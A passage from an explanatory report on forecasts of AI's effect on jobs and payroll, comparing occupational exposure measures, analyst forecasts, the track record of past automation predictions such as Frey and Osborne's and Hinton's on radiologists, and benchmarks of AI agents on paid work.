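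The high case also assumes more than the ratings support. An E1 label means that AI at least halves the time a task takes. If AI exactly halves the time and the number of claims stays the same, insurers can cut at most 50% of the labor on the tasks they use it for. An 80% cut requires AI to save at least 80% of the time or insurers to handle fewer claims.

Saved hours also don't always add up to whole jobs. In the middle case, AI frees 13% of all clerks' time. An office with 100 clerks could manage with 87, but an office with three would save only about two-fifths of one job. The smaller office might cut someone's hours or, more likely, give the clerks something else to do.

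Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise exposure measures for leaving out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that affect how likely adoption is and how fast it happens. Forecasters who use the measures must account for these factors themselves, and a precise-looking exposure score can make the final figure seem better supported than it is.

### How far exposure measures disagree

The ratings depend on which AI model produces them. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, applied the Eloundou rubric with three leading models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, ranging from 14% to 51% according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. One model rated 3% of occupations as high-risk, and another rated 51%. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

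Even a single model can give inconsistent ratings. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found that more than 20% of the labels changed when they changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Fewer than 1.6% changed when the models had news reports, research abstracts and descriptions of working conditions to reason from. This evidence makes the ratings more consistent but not necessarily correct, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

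Mouchel and colleagues found that the largest difference between their later index and the Eloundou ratings came from the credit given to software that doesn't exist yet. They counted US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5, using different weights for tasks that need additional software or the ability to interpret images.

| Weight for these tasks | Workers, Eloundou ratings | Workers, 2026 index |
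|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot settle the right weight, because the weight is a judgement about how much unrealised potential should count today. This is less true of a forecast for a specific date, where the weight becomes a prediction of how much of the software will be in place at firms by then. A forecaster who uses the 0.5 weight to allow for investment, and then assumes slow adoption because investment takes time, discounts the estimate twice for the same investment.

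Some occupations' scores changed substantially in the 2026 index. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. A forecast for a law firm could therefore change substantially depending on which index it used, even if the forecast for the whole economy barely changed.

Other measures rank occupations differently because they define exposure differently. Steele and Cruz compared several of them. The Eloundou ratings of full automation put telephone operators first. A measure by Felten and colleagues, which links AI applications to human abilities such as verbal reasoning, put genetic counsellors first. Webb's measure, which matches the wording of AI patents to job descriptions, put wastewater treatment operators first. Measures from before language models, including Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimates, had little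 in common with the newer ones.

Recent measures of what AI could do agree more closely. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the Eloundou scores and those of Felten and colleagues. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 62% of the variation across 11 indices, and that a second factor separates augmentation from the replacement of workers. A reliable ranking is useful to economists comparing more and less exposed occupations. A forecast of savings also needs the level of exposure, and two measures can rank every occupation identically while one gives scores twice as high as the other.

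Most of these indices describe what AI can do now, or could do in 2023. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) instead rates how easily developers could train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a score for each attempt. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks score near the top because a computer can simulate their work and check the result. Power plant operators also score high, although they write little and rank low on measures of exposure to language models. Chief executives and musicians score low, although they rank high on those measures.

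This index relates more directly to the claim that agents will take over whole tasks, because developers build training environments to make AI do a task by itself. But Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink warn against reading it as an employment forecast, partly because the wages saved may not cover the cost of building the training environment.

### Measures built from actual use

Estimates based on records of what people do with AI still involve guesswork, because chatbot users are not a cross-section of the workforce. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) compared the occupations represented in Claude conversations with US employment. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of business use, but only 3.4% of jobs. Food preparation workers held 8.8% of jobs and accounted for 0.7% of conversations.

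Yin and Ogut then tested how much this matters for estimates of job losses. They changed the source of the usage records but kept the method and employment data the same. Switching from Claude's consumer records to its business records reversed the sign of the estimated effect on employment. Reweighting the records to match the workforce shrank the estimated effect by 42% for Microsoft's Copilot and by 93% for Claude, which left the Claude estimate indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that usage records are a better measure of AI helping its users than of AI replacing other workers.

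Usage-based scores also depend on assumptions. Steele and Cruz built one from Claude and ChatGPT records. For most of the tasks that people bring to Claude most often, they assumed that AI could do 80% of the task. They assumed 5% for any task with no recorded queries, which was the case for about 85% of all tasks. As Mouchel and colleagues point out, the measure by Anthropic's researchers counts a task as exposed only if Eloundou and colleagues had already scored it at 0.5 or higher. Any agreement between those two measures is therefore partly a result of this rule.

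Exposure also varies between countries. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model judge whether automating each of 18,797 tasks would be economically credible in each of 124 countries. The exposed share ran from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43.2% of tasks were exposed under the US ratings but not under ratings for the country's own conditions. A company that applies US ratings to its worldwide payroll could therefore overstate its savings abroad, where wages are often lower too.

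### Manual work and robots

Measures of exposure to language models give low scores to most physical work, so they can't support forecasts about robots. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, built a measure of exposure to robots for 774 occupations. They listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground. A language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities in O\*NET, such as manual dexterity. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities that are closely related to the robot capabilities.

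Pile-driver operators were the most exposed to robots, and sewing machine operators, loggers and lorry drivers were also in the top ten. Across 22 broad job families, the ranking for robots was almost the reverse of the ranking for language AI, with a correlation of −0.93. Construction was the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to language AI. Exposure to robots was also higher in lower-paid occupations, where replacing a worker saves less in wages.

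Together, the two kinds of measure cover most of the labour market, which may explain why some forecasts claim that AI will affect nearly every job. But Sartor and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound that doesn't account for current hardware, cost or safety rules. Airline pilots rank 14th, although airlines would need much more than a capable robot to operate without pilots.

The robotics scores also can't go into the formula used for the claims clerks, because they measure how far an occupation is from the average, not the share of its work a robot could do. The top score, 2.11, is 2.11 standard deviations above the average. To calculate payroll savings, an analyst would first have to estimate how much of each job a robot could do.

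### Whether automating a task pays

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the cost and the wage savings of automating tasks with computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. In one example, a bakery employs five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save at most $14,400 a year, much less than it would cost to develop and maintain a vision system. A company with 500 such bakers would save up to $1.44 million a year, which might cover the cost.

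The researchers estimated that, at the costs of the time, automation would be worthwhile for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks. Sartor and colleagues cite this as evidence that exposure overstates what firms would automate. The share could grow if systems became cheaper or if a supplier spread the cost of one system over many bakeries.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, extended this reasoning to the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated the effect on total factor productivity, which is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. For modest changes, his formula is:

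**productivity gain = share of the economy's output from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks**

For example, if tasks that make up 10% of the economy become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 2% fewer resources.

Acemoglu used the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to estimate that about 20% of work was exposed. He then applied the 23% from the vision study to estimate that firms would profitably automate 4.6% of work within ten years. Experiments with AI assistants in writing and customer support suggested average savings of 27% of labour costs. Since labour makes up a little over half of total costs, the total saving on the affected tasks would be about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years.

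The same inputs imply that the economy's labour costs would fall by about 1.2% (4.6% × 27%). Anyone who forecasts much larger payroll savings across the economy must believe that at least one of these inputs is far too low.

There is a good case that Acemoglu's inputs are too low, because all of them predate modern agents. The exposure ratings describe the models of early 2023, and the experiments studied AI that helped a worker with one step. The vision study assumed that firms had to build a system for each specific purpose, whereas a firm can now give a general agent many tasks by writing instructions. If half of all work were exposed, half of that were profitable to automate, and AI saved half of the labour cost of those tasks, total labour costs would fall by 12.5% and productivity would rise by about 7%, ten times Acemoglu's figure.

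Those halves are invented. Newer exposure ratings also aren't consistently higher. Mouchel and colleagues used a rubric that assumes an agent with a browser and office software. When their models rated tasks without supporting evidence, the average score was 0.47, compared with 0.35 in the Eloundou ratings. With evidence and details of the workplace, the average fell to 0.31. The stronger argument against Acemoglu's estimate is therefore that agents have become cheaper to deploy and save more time on each task, not that they can help with many more tasks.

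### What the analysts' forecasts count

Four widely quoted forecasts build on assumptions about what AI can take over, but they predict different things. Morgan Stanley estimated savings, as Lichtenberg reported. Goldman Sachs forecast how many workers would be displaced, Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* forecasts how many jobs will be lost, and the consulting firm McKinsey forecast how many workers would change occupations.

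| Forecaster | Figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, August 2025 | $920 billion a year for S&P 500 companies, after "many years" | Lower costs and higher revenue |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | Up to 9% of workers | Gross losses, including people who then find other work |
| Forrester | 6.1% of US jobs by 2030 | Jobs lost to AI and other automation |
| McKinsey | 6–16 million US workers by 2035 | Workers who change occupation |

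Morgan Stanley's figure equals 41% of the pay bill of S&P 500 companies, which implies a pay bill of about $2.2 trillion. If the whole benefit came from payroll, these companies would have to cut staff spending by about two-fifths. Payroll is the largest source of the benefit, and if it supplied only half, the cut would still be about a fifth. Acemoglu's inputs imply savings of about 1.2% of payroll, although they cover ten years and the whole US economy, and leave out robots.

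However, the estimate probably doesn't describe a cash saving of that size, because Morgan Stanley included the extra revenue and higher margins that companies could earn when AI frees employees for more valuable work. If a salesperson uses ten hours a week saved by AI to win new customers, the company benefits but its payroll stays the same. The $920 billion is a net figure, but Lichtenberg doesn't explain which costs the bank subtracted or how it divided the total between payroll and revenue. Without that split, nobody can use the forecast to calculate the agent share of savings.

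The bank's forecast included humanoid robots as well as software agents. Its analysts expected agents mostly to reassign tasks rather than eliminate whole jobs, and saw a more direct risk of replacement from robots in logistics and shops. The part of the forecast most clearly linked to job cuts therefore depends on machines that Metaculus forecasters still considered experimental.

Some of the industry figures look more dramatic than they are because they measure the benefit against earnings. For retailers of everyday goods, the potential benefit exceeded 100% of forecast earnings for 2026, which can happen because these companies have large payrolls and thin profits. A shop that pays $100 million in wages and earns $10 million would reach 100% with a benefit worth a tenth of its wages.

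Morgan Stanley had enough data for about 90% of the index and saw a "significant risk" that some companies would not fully adopt the technology. Adoption was still far from complete in 2026. Sartor and colleagues cite research by Yu and colleagues, who found AI deeply integrated in only 11% of S&P 500 companies. A forecast that assumes full adoption estimates the potential benefit but gives no date by which to check whether companies have achieved it.

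Goldman's 9% is the top of a range, so a much smaller loss would also fit the forecast. The bank's earlier *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) estimated that AI would displace 6–7% of US workers but raise unemployment by only about half a percentage point during the transition, because most of them would find new work. An employer's payroll falls when a job goes, whether or not the worker finds another one, so gross displacement is more relevant to companies' savings than net employment, which matters more for the economy.

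Forrester expects AI and automation to eliminate 10.4 million US jobs by 2030. It attributes half of these losses, about 5 million jobs or 3% of the US total, to generative AI, including agents. It expects AI to reshape 20% of jobs, more than three times as many as it expects to be lost. In its public summary, Forrester doesn't explain its method or say whether it subtracted new jobs.

That omission makes the forecast hard to compare with others. If 6.1% is a net loss, it is close to the pessimistic end of the middle half of Metaculus forecasts for 2030, a fall of 6.2%. If it is a gross loss, it could be consistent with the median Metaculus forecast, a fall of only 0.9%, as long as employers created enough jobs elsewhere. Total employment in 2030 could refute the forecast only if it is for a net loss.

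McKinsey's figure is even further from a count of lost jobs because it measures changes of occupation. It includes a claims clerk who retrains as a nurse, even if total employment stays the same. It leaves out a clerk who loses one job and finds the same kind of job at another insurer, although the first insurer cut its payroll. The upper end of the range is nearly three times the lower end.

On Forrester's base of about 170 million jobs, McKinsey's range would be roughly 4% to 9%, and Goldman's maximum would be about 15 million workers. The three forecasts therefore look similar, but this is weak evidence that any of them is right, because they count different events over different periods. None of the headline figures gives the share of companies' savings that would come from replacing staff with agents.

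## How earlier automation forecasts turned out

The most famous estimate of automatable work came ten years before researchers began rating tasks for language models. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) counted more than 4,100 citations of the work by August 2019 and listed studies that had applied its scores to other countries, including Finland and South Africa. Enough time has passed to compare the estimate, and forecasts from the same decade about radiologists, factory workers and truck drivers, with what happened to those jobs.

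### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

Carl Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, began with 70 occupations they felt confident about. With other machine learning researchers, they read each occupation's description in O\*NET and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They labelled the occupation 1 if the equipment could and 0 if it could not. The 37 occupations labelled 1 included accountants, cashiers, taxi drivers and dishwashers. Surgeons, lawyers, plumbers and hairdressers were labelled 0.

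To extend these labels to other occupations, they identified three "engineering bottlenecks", kinds of work they expected to stay hard to automate. They used nine O\*NET measures to estimate how much of each an occupation requires.

| Bottleneck | Why it was hard to automate in 2013 | O\*NET measures |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Robots struggled with clutter and irregular objects | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space |
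| Creative intelligence | Nobody could specify precisely what makes an idea valuable | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Software could not reliably recognise emotions or draw on common sense | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others |

A statistical classifier then learned how the nine measures related to the 70 labels, and assigned a probability of automation to all 702 occupations. It calculated a score, *f*, from an occupation's nine measures and converted it to a probability:

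**probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))**

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70%. The classifier could pick up curved relationships and combinations of measures, which a weighted sum would miss.

Frey and Osborne tested their model on 100 random splits of the labelled occupations, each time training it on half and having it predict the labels of the rest. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels fitted the nine measures consistently, but the test could not show whether the labels were right, because nobody had yet automated the jobs.

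Finally, they counted every job in an occupation with a probability of at least 0.7 as high risk. That put 47% of US employment at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

### What they did and did not predict

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Counting from publication, that is roughly 2023 to 2033, so the later date is still years away. They estimated only whether machines could substitute for people, and left out economic growth, cheaper products and new kinds of work. They said they were not forecasting how the mix of occupations would change.

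Frey and Osborne were less cautious elsewhere in "The Future of Employment", where they suggested reading their probabilities of automation as a rough timeline, with high-probability occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They expected a first wave to replace most workers in transport and logistics, most office support staff, and workers in production.

The 47% is therefore mainly an estimate of what machines would be able to do, but many readers took it as a forecast of job losses. Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, treats it as implying that the number of jobs would fall by 47% in 20 years. Employment data can refute that reading, but they can't directly refute the claim that machines would be able to do the work.

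Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, also doubt the capability estimate. They find it hard to see how accountants and auditors could be labelled fully automatable when the O\*NET tasks for the occupation include interviewing workers and advising managers. Labellers were also asked to assume that data would be available, although gathering information is an important part of many skilled jobs. Manual dexterity was supposed to be a bottleneck to automation, but occupations that need more of it received higher automation probabilities on average.

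Frey and Osborne's headline figure also depended on the cut-off they chose. Coelli and Borland recalculated the figure and got 48.2% at the original cut-off, but very different results at others.

| Probability that counts as high risk | Share of US jobs at high risk |
|---|---|
| 0.50 or more | 64.2% |
| 0.70 or more | 48.2% |
| 0.90 or more | 31.2% |
| 0.95 or more | 16.7% |

Later estimates were much lower. In *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that high-risk occupations often contain many tasks that are hard to automate. In a follow-up paper, they put the US share of jobs at risk at 9%. According to Hyee, OECD researchers who also allowed for differences between jobs in the same occupation estimated 10% for the United States and an average of 14% across countries. However, Coelli and Borland argue that the 9% figure is low mainly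 because the survey behind it sorted workers into only 39 broad occupations, which blurred the differences between risky and safe ones.

### What happened to the occupations at risk

Three studies compare risk scores with later employment. Coelli and Borland cover the United States from 2013 to 2018. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) covers 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, covers the United States from 2019 to 2024.

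| Study | Change in employment, riskier occupations | Change in employment, safer occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland, 2013–18 | +7.4% | +10.9% |
| OECD, 2012–19 | +6% | +18% |
| Broady and colleagues, 2019–24 | −3% (high risk), −6% (moderate risk) | +8% |

Coelli and Borland had the most complete data, covering 701 of the 702 occupations. The 3.5 percentage point gap in growth between high-risk occupations and the rest could have been due to chance. The relationship was clearer when they used the full range of automation probabilities. Over five years, an occupation with a probability of 1 grew by 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0, but the probabilities explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth.

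Coelli and Borland also checked whether Frey and Osborne's probabilities added anything to a simpler method, used by economists since 2003, that sorts jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is mainly mental or manual. Routine mental jobs, such as office administration and sales, grew by only about 1%, while the other three groups grew by 11–12%. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for these groups, they could no longer detect any effect of the probabilities. The two methods largely overlap, since Frey and Osborne rated 81% of routine mental jobs as high risk but only 12% of non-routine mental jobs.

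Some individual predictions were badly wrong. Frey and Osborne considered personal care aides to be at high risk of automation, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018.

The OECD found a larger gap, but it tested its own risk estimates rather than Frey and Osborne's. It published those estimates in 2018, using a survey from 2012, when most of the test period was already over. Food preparation assistants had the highest estimated risk of all 38 occupations but were among the fastest growing. Employment did not grow more slowly in countries with more jobs at risk, or in countries that added more robots. The OECD suggests this is because automation raised productivity, which lowered prices and increased demand.

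Of the three, only Broady and colleagues found that employment fell in riskier occupations, but their sample is small and unusual. They could match only 70 occupations, drawn from lists of those that scored highest and lowest for how well Microsoft's Copilot can help with the work. They also averaged the occupations without weighting them by size, so prosthodontists, a small dental specialty, count as much as customer service representatives. Fashion models, whose employment rose by 131%, raise the high-risk average. Without them, that group's average change would be about −6%, the same as for the moderate-risk group.

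The period the researchers studied also includes the pandemic, and they do not claim that automation caused the declines. The Copilot scores showed the opposite pattern. Employment grew by 4% in the occupations where Copilot was most useful and ended slightly below its 2019 level in those where it was least useful.

Handel checked the examples that writers on automation liked to use. From four widely read works, he identified 11 occupations that seemed threatened by AI and robots but had been largely unaffected by earlier computers.

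| Occupation | Change in US jobs, 2008–18 |
|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +49.4% |
| Personal financial advisers | +30.4% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +29.7% |
| Labourers and material movers | +27.5% |
| Radiologists | +11.8% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +8.9% |
| Janitors and cleaners | +1.2% |
| Forklift and industrial tractor operators | +0.8% |
| Landscaping workers | 0.0% |
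| Maids and housekeepers | −0.3% |
| Surgeons | −30.0% |
| **All occupations** | **+6.6%** |

Employment fell sharply only among surgeons, and Handel thinks robots were probably not the reason. These figures don't test Frey and Osborne's ranking, because the examples came from several writers. Frey and Osborne had labelled surgeons as not automatable.

Ten years can also be too short to test a forecast. Employment of interpreters grew by half in the decade Handel studied, but fell by 9% between 2019 and 2024, according to Broady and colleagues. Employment of customer service representatives grew by 32% in the first period and fell by 7% in the second. Translation software and chatbots may have contributed to the declines, although the pandemic makes the cause hard to isolate.

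### A poor guide to how many, a better guide to which

As a forecast of lost jobs, 47% was far too high for the years studied so far. High-risk occupations made up about 48% of jobs, so if automation caused the whole 3.5-point gap that Coelli and Borland found between them and other occupations, it would have eliminated jobs equal to about 1.7% of the 2013 total. After five years, the economy would have had about 1.5% fewer jobs than without automation. This calculation misses any losses that affected both groups equally, but those would have to be enormous to bring the total close to 47%.

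The ranking did better, because the safest occupations grew fastest in all three studies. A company could have used it in 2013 to guess which departments would need relatively fewer people, such as data entry and office administration, but not to estimate how much payroll it would save there. The company could have made much the same guess by asking which jobs were routine.

A 47% decline is unusual in Handel's longer-run figures. Only 81 of the 669 occupations he could follow lost more than 45% of their jobs between 1999 and 2018. Those 81 occupations lost 4.4 million jobs, 3.8% of the 1999 total, and offshoring and trade caused some of those losses. Total employment rose by 17% over the same period.

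### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, as a physician recalls in The New Republic. He allowed that it might take ten years, a deadline that has now arrived, and added that there were already plenty of radiologists.

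Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice also required judgements outside Hinton's field, about demand for scans, the other work radiologists do, and how hospitals adopt technology.

Much of what was predicted about the technology has come true. Handel cites many studies in which AI matched or beat radiologists and other medical professionals at interpreting images. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours, put urgent scans first and sometimes draft a preliminary interpretation. But radiologists still have to be able to recognise when the system is wrong. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University explains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026)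 that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are false.

The number of US radiologists mainly treating patients rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019, according to American Medical Association figures that Handel cites. Their share of all physicians fell from 4.35% to 4.26%, but it had been declining since 2010, well before Hinton's talk. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

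Radiologists who spoke to CNN attributed the growth to an ageing population and greater use of imaging. As a hypothetical example, if AI lets each radiologist handle 30% more scans but doctors order 40% more, hospitals need about 8% more radiologists (1.40 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.08). To halve the number of radiologists despite that 40% increase, AI would have to make each one 2.8 times as productive.

The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* argues that Hinton reduced radiology to image analysis. Hinton later told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. This is a fair defence of his technical claim, but not of his advice to stop training radiologists. A new radiologist needs about five years of training after medical school, so a halt in 2016 would have started to reduce the supply in the early 2020s. The physician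 in The New Republic knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions, and describes a record shortage with months-long backlogs at some centres. If many students did the same, the forecast contributed to the shortage.

Some staff shortages in radiology are not evidence against Hinton's forecast, though. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points to a shortfall of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who interpret the images.

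### Factory robots and truck drivers

In 2011 Terry Gou, chairman of Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer that assembles iPhones, announced that the company would go from about 10,000 robots to a million within three years. Frey and Osborne noted that Foxconn employed 1.2 million people and cited its investment in robots as a sign that rising Chinese wages were pushing employers to automate. By 2016, two years after the deadline, Foxconn had installed about 40,000 robots in China, 4% of the target.

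Foxconn's plan was already unrealistic in 2011, given how many robots were being made. Frey and Osborne report that manufacturers sold a record 166,000 industrial robots worldwide that year. Foxconn would have needed about 330,000 a year, twice that number. It still cut jobs at some sites. A local official told the *South China Morning Post* in 2016 that robots had allowed one Foxconn factory in Kunshan to go from 110,000 workers to 50,000. The official's account can't establish how much of the fall was due to weaker orders, but it does show that a company can miss its robot target and still cut many jobs.

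Frey and Osborne were also too optimistic about cheap general-purpose robots. They described Baxter, a $22,000 robot that workers could teach movements by guiding its arms, and expected such models to spread through simple manufacturing and service work. Baxter's maker, Rethink Robotics, closed in 2018.

Forecasters often used truck drivers as an example because self-driving cars were improving quickly. Frey and Osborne labelled light truck drivers, bus drivers and taxi drivers as automatable and expected transport to be part of the first wave of automation. But the number of heavy truck drivers in the United States rose from 1.80 million in 2008 to 1.96 million in 2018. That was below the 2.03 million that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected, but far above what the automation forecasts implied. For 2019 to 2029, the bureau projected growth of only 1.5%.

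Handel also points out that some writers overcounted the jobs at risk from self-driving trucks. They gave a figure of three million drivers, when only about 1.7 million drove heavy trucks. Even that group includes people such as cement truck drivers, who don't make the long motorway journeys that suit the technology best.

Frey and Osborne called forklifts "imminently automatable" and gave the job of driving them a 93% probability of automation. Employment in that occupation barely changed between 2008 and 2018, then grew 28% between 2019 and 2024, according to Broady and colleagues. Handel suggests that online shopping may have supported these jobs in the earlier period.

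Similar forecasts about service work fared no better. In 2012 a San Francisco start-up demonstrated a machine that could reportedly make 350 hamburgers an hour, and some writers concluded that fast food employment could fall by 25–50% by around 2030. So far it has risen sharply. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, but 16 years later the number of maids and housekeepers had hardly changed. Vacuuming is only one part of their job, and the robots can't do other parts, such as making beds.

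### Research firms' forecasts that are now due

Research firms often give a number and a date, which should make their forecasts easier to check. But the exact wording matters, because "displaced", "eliminated" and "converted" can mean different things.

| Forecast | What it predicted | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2014 | One job in three "converted to software, robots and smart machines" | 2025 | Missed |
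| Forrester, 2016 | Robots eliminate 6% of US jobs, starting with customer service | 2021 | Missed as a net loss; gross loss unknown |
| World Economic Forum, 2020 | 85 million jobs "may be displaced" and 97 million new roles "may emerge" | 2025 | Impossible to score |
| Gartner, 2024 | 20% of organisations use AI to flatten their structure and remove more than half of their middle management posts | End of 2026 | Almost certain to miss |

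Peter Sondergaard, then Gartner's head of research, made the 2014 forecast at a company conference. US payrolls grew from about 140 million jobs in late 2014 to nearly 160 million in 2025, which rules out a net loss of a third. The forecast also looks far too high if "converted" meant gross losses, with displaced workers finding other jobs. By Handel's count, all the occupations that shrank by more than 5% between 1999 and 2018 together lost jobs equal to only 7.4% of the 1999 total. Gartner's forecast would have required more than four times that loss in little more than half the time. Occupational totals hide some losses that new hiring offset, but a change on that scale would have been hard to miss.

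Forrester's forecast was wrong if it meant a net loss of jobs, because the United States had more jobs at the end of 2021 than in 2016, even after the pandemic. Customer service, where Forrester expected the losses to start, had grown to 3.0 million jobs by 2019. A gross loss of 6% is harder to rule out, because nobody counted how many jobs software and robots eliminated before other hiring made up for them. Forrester now forecasts that AI and automation will eliminate 6.1% of US jobs by 2030, which is almost the same share with a deadline nine years later. The new forecast could still be right, since the technology is much better, but Forrester's record does not make it more credible.

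The World Economic Forum based its figures on a survey of employers in 26 economies. Many people quoted the 85 million jobs that may disappear without the 97 million new roles that may emerge, although together they amount to a net gain of 12 million. No statistical office records whether a job was lost or created because of "a shift in the division of labour" between people and machines, and the word "may" makes the forecast even harder to refute. Total employment in those economies can't show whether the forecast was right either, because it also depends on population growth, recessions and the pandemic.

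Gartner forecast that a fifth of organisations would use AI to remove more than half of their middle management posts, and the forecast period ends in a few weeks. If the forecast had come true and those organisations were of typical size, at least 10% of all middle management posts would have gone. Official statistics have no category for middle managers, so an exact count is impossible. But Gartner itself has said that outright staff reductions through AI are not yet in use at scale. Yu and colleagues also found that only 11% of S&P 500 companies had deeply integrated AI, which makes it implausible that 20% of organisations had used it to remove half of their middle management posts.

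These forecasts are not a fair sample of what research firms predicted, because people remember and check bold numbers more often than cautious ones. They still show that a precise figure from a well-known firm is not by itself evidence of a sound method.

### Whether AI agents break the pattern

Most of the employment data in these tests end before 2020, and even the latest end in 2024, when few companies had capable agents. The tests therefore can't rule out large job losses from agents.

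The strongest reason to expect a different outcome is that AI has weakened the bottlenecks Frey and Osborne relied on. They thought occupations requiring high creative or social intelligence were unlikely to be automated within a decade or two. Broady and colleagues review evidence that AI has already partly overcome these limits. In one experiment, people rated jokes by an early version of ChatGPT as at least as funny as jokes by humans. In another study, several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. Spotify said in February 2026 that, because of AI, its best developers had written no code themselves since December. Robots have improved too, and one of Boston Dynamics' humanoids can recover after dropping an object without special training for each task.

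If their figure is read as a job forecast, Frey and Osborne overestimated job losses and underestimated progress in the abilities that were supposed to protect the remaining jobs. Todd's tally of recent AI forecasts shows a similar combination of fast technical progress and slow job loss.

When earlier technology took over part of a job, many workers moved to the tasks it could not do, or to new tasks it had created. A general-purpose AI agent that can learn both kinds of task would leave workers with fewer tasks to move to. Broady and colleagues cite the economist David Autor's concern that digital technologies may no longer create new tasks as quickly as before. Software also spreads faster than machinery. Foxconn had to wait for factories to build its robots, whereas a company can start thousands of copies of an agent as soon as it has the computing power and the budget.

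However, greater capability addresses only one reason the old forecasts failed. AI became good at reading scans, but hospitals still wanted more radiologists. Warehouses added robots and hired more forklift drivers because people ordered more goods. Even when an agent can do more tasks, demand can still grow, and it may still be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Greater capability changes the outcome most where an agent can do nearly the whole job and customers don't want much more of the work.

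Between 1999 and 2018, US employment fell by 66% among data entry keyers, 80% among word processors and typists, and 90% among telephone operators, according to Handel. These occupations were too small to have much effect on total employment. If agents break this pattern, declines of this size should appear in many large occupations at once. In Handel's data, only 15% of occupations, with 9% of jobs in 1999, shrank by a quarter or more per decade.

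## Tests of AI agents on paid work

Three tests come close to asking whether an agent could take over someone's work, because they use assignments that people do for pay and set a professional standard for the results. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on freelance projects. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used tasks from 44 occupations. The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's tasks, with the latest results in Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

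| Test | What the score counts | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Projects that a client would accept and that match a professional's work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Blind comparisons in which experts rate the AI's work as good as an expert's or better | 47.6% (September 2025) | 83% (March 2026) |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Requirements that the AI's work meets, averaged over tasks | 65% (October 2026) | 82% (November 2026) |

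These percentages aren't comparable. In November, an agent met 82% of Epoch AI's requirements without finishing a single task to the standard.

### Freelance projects

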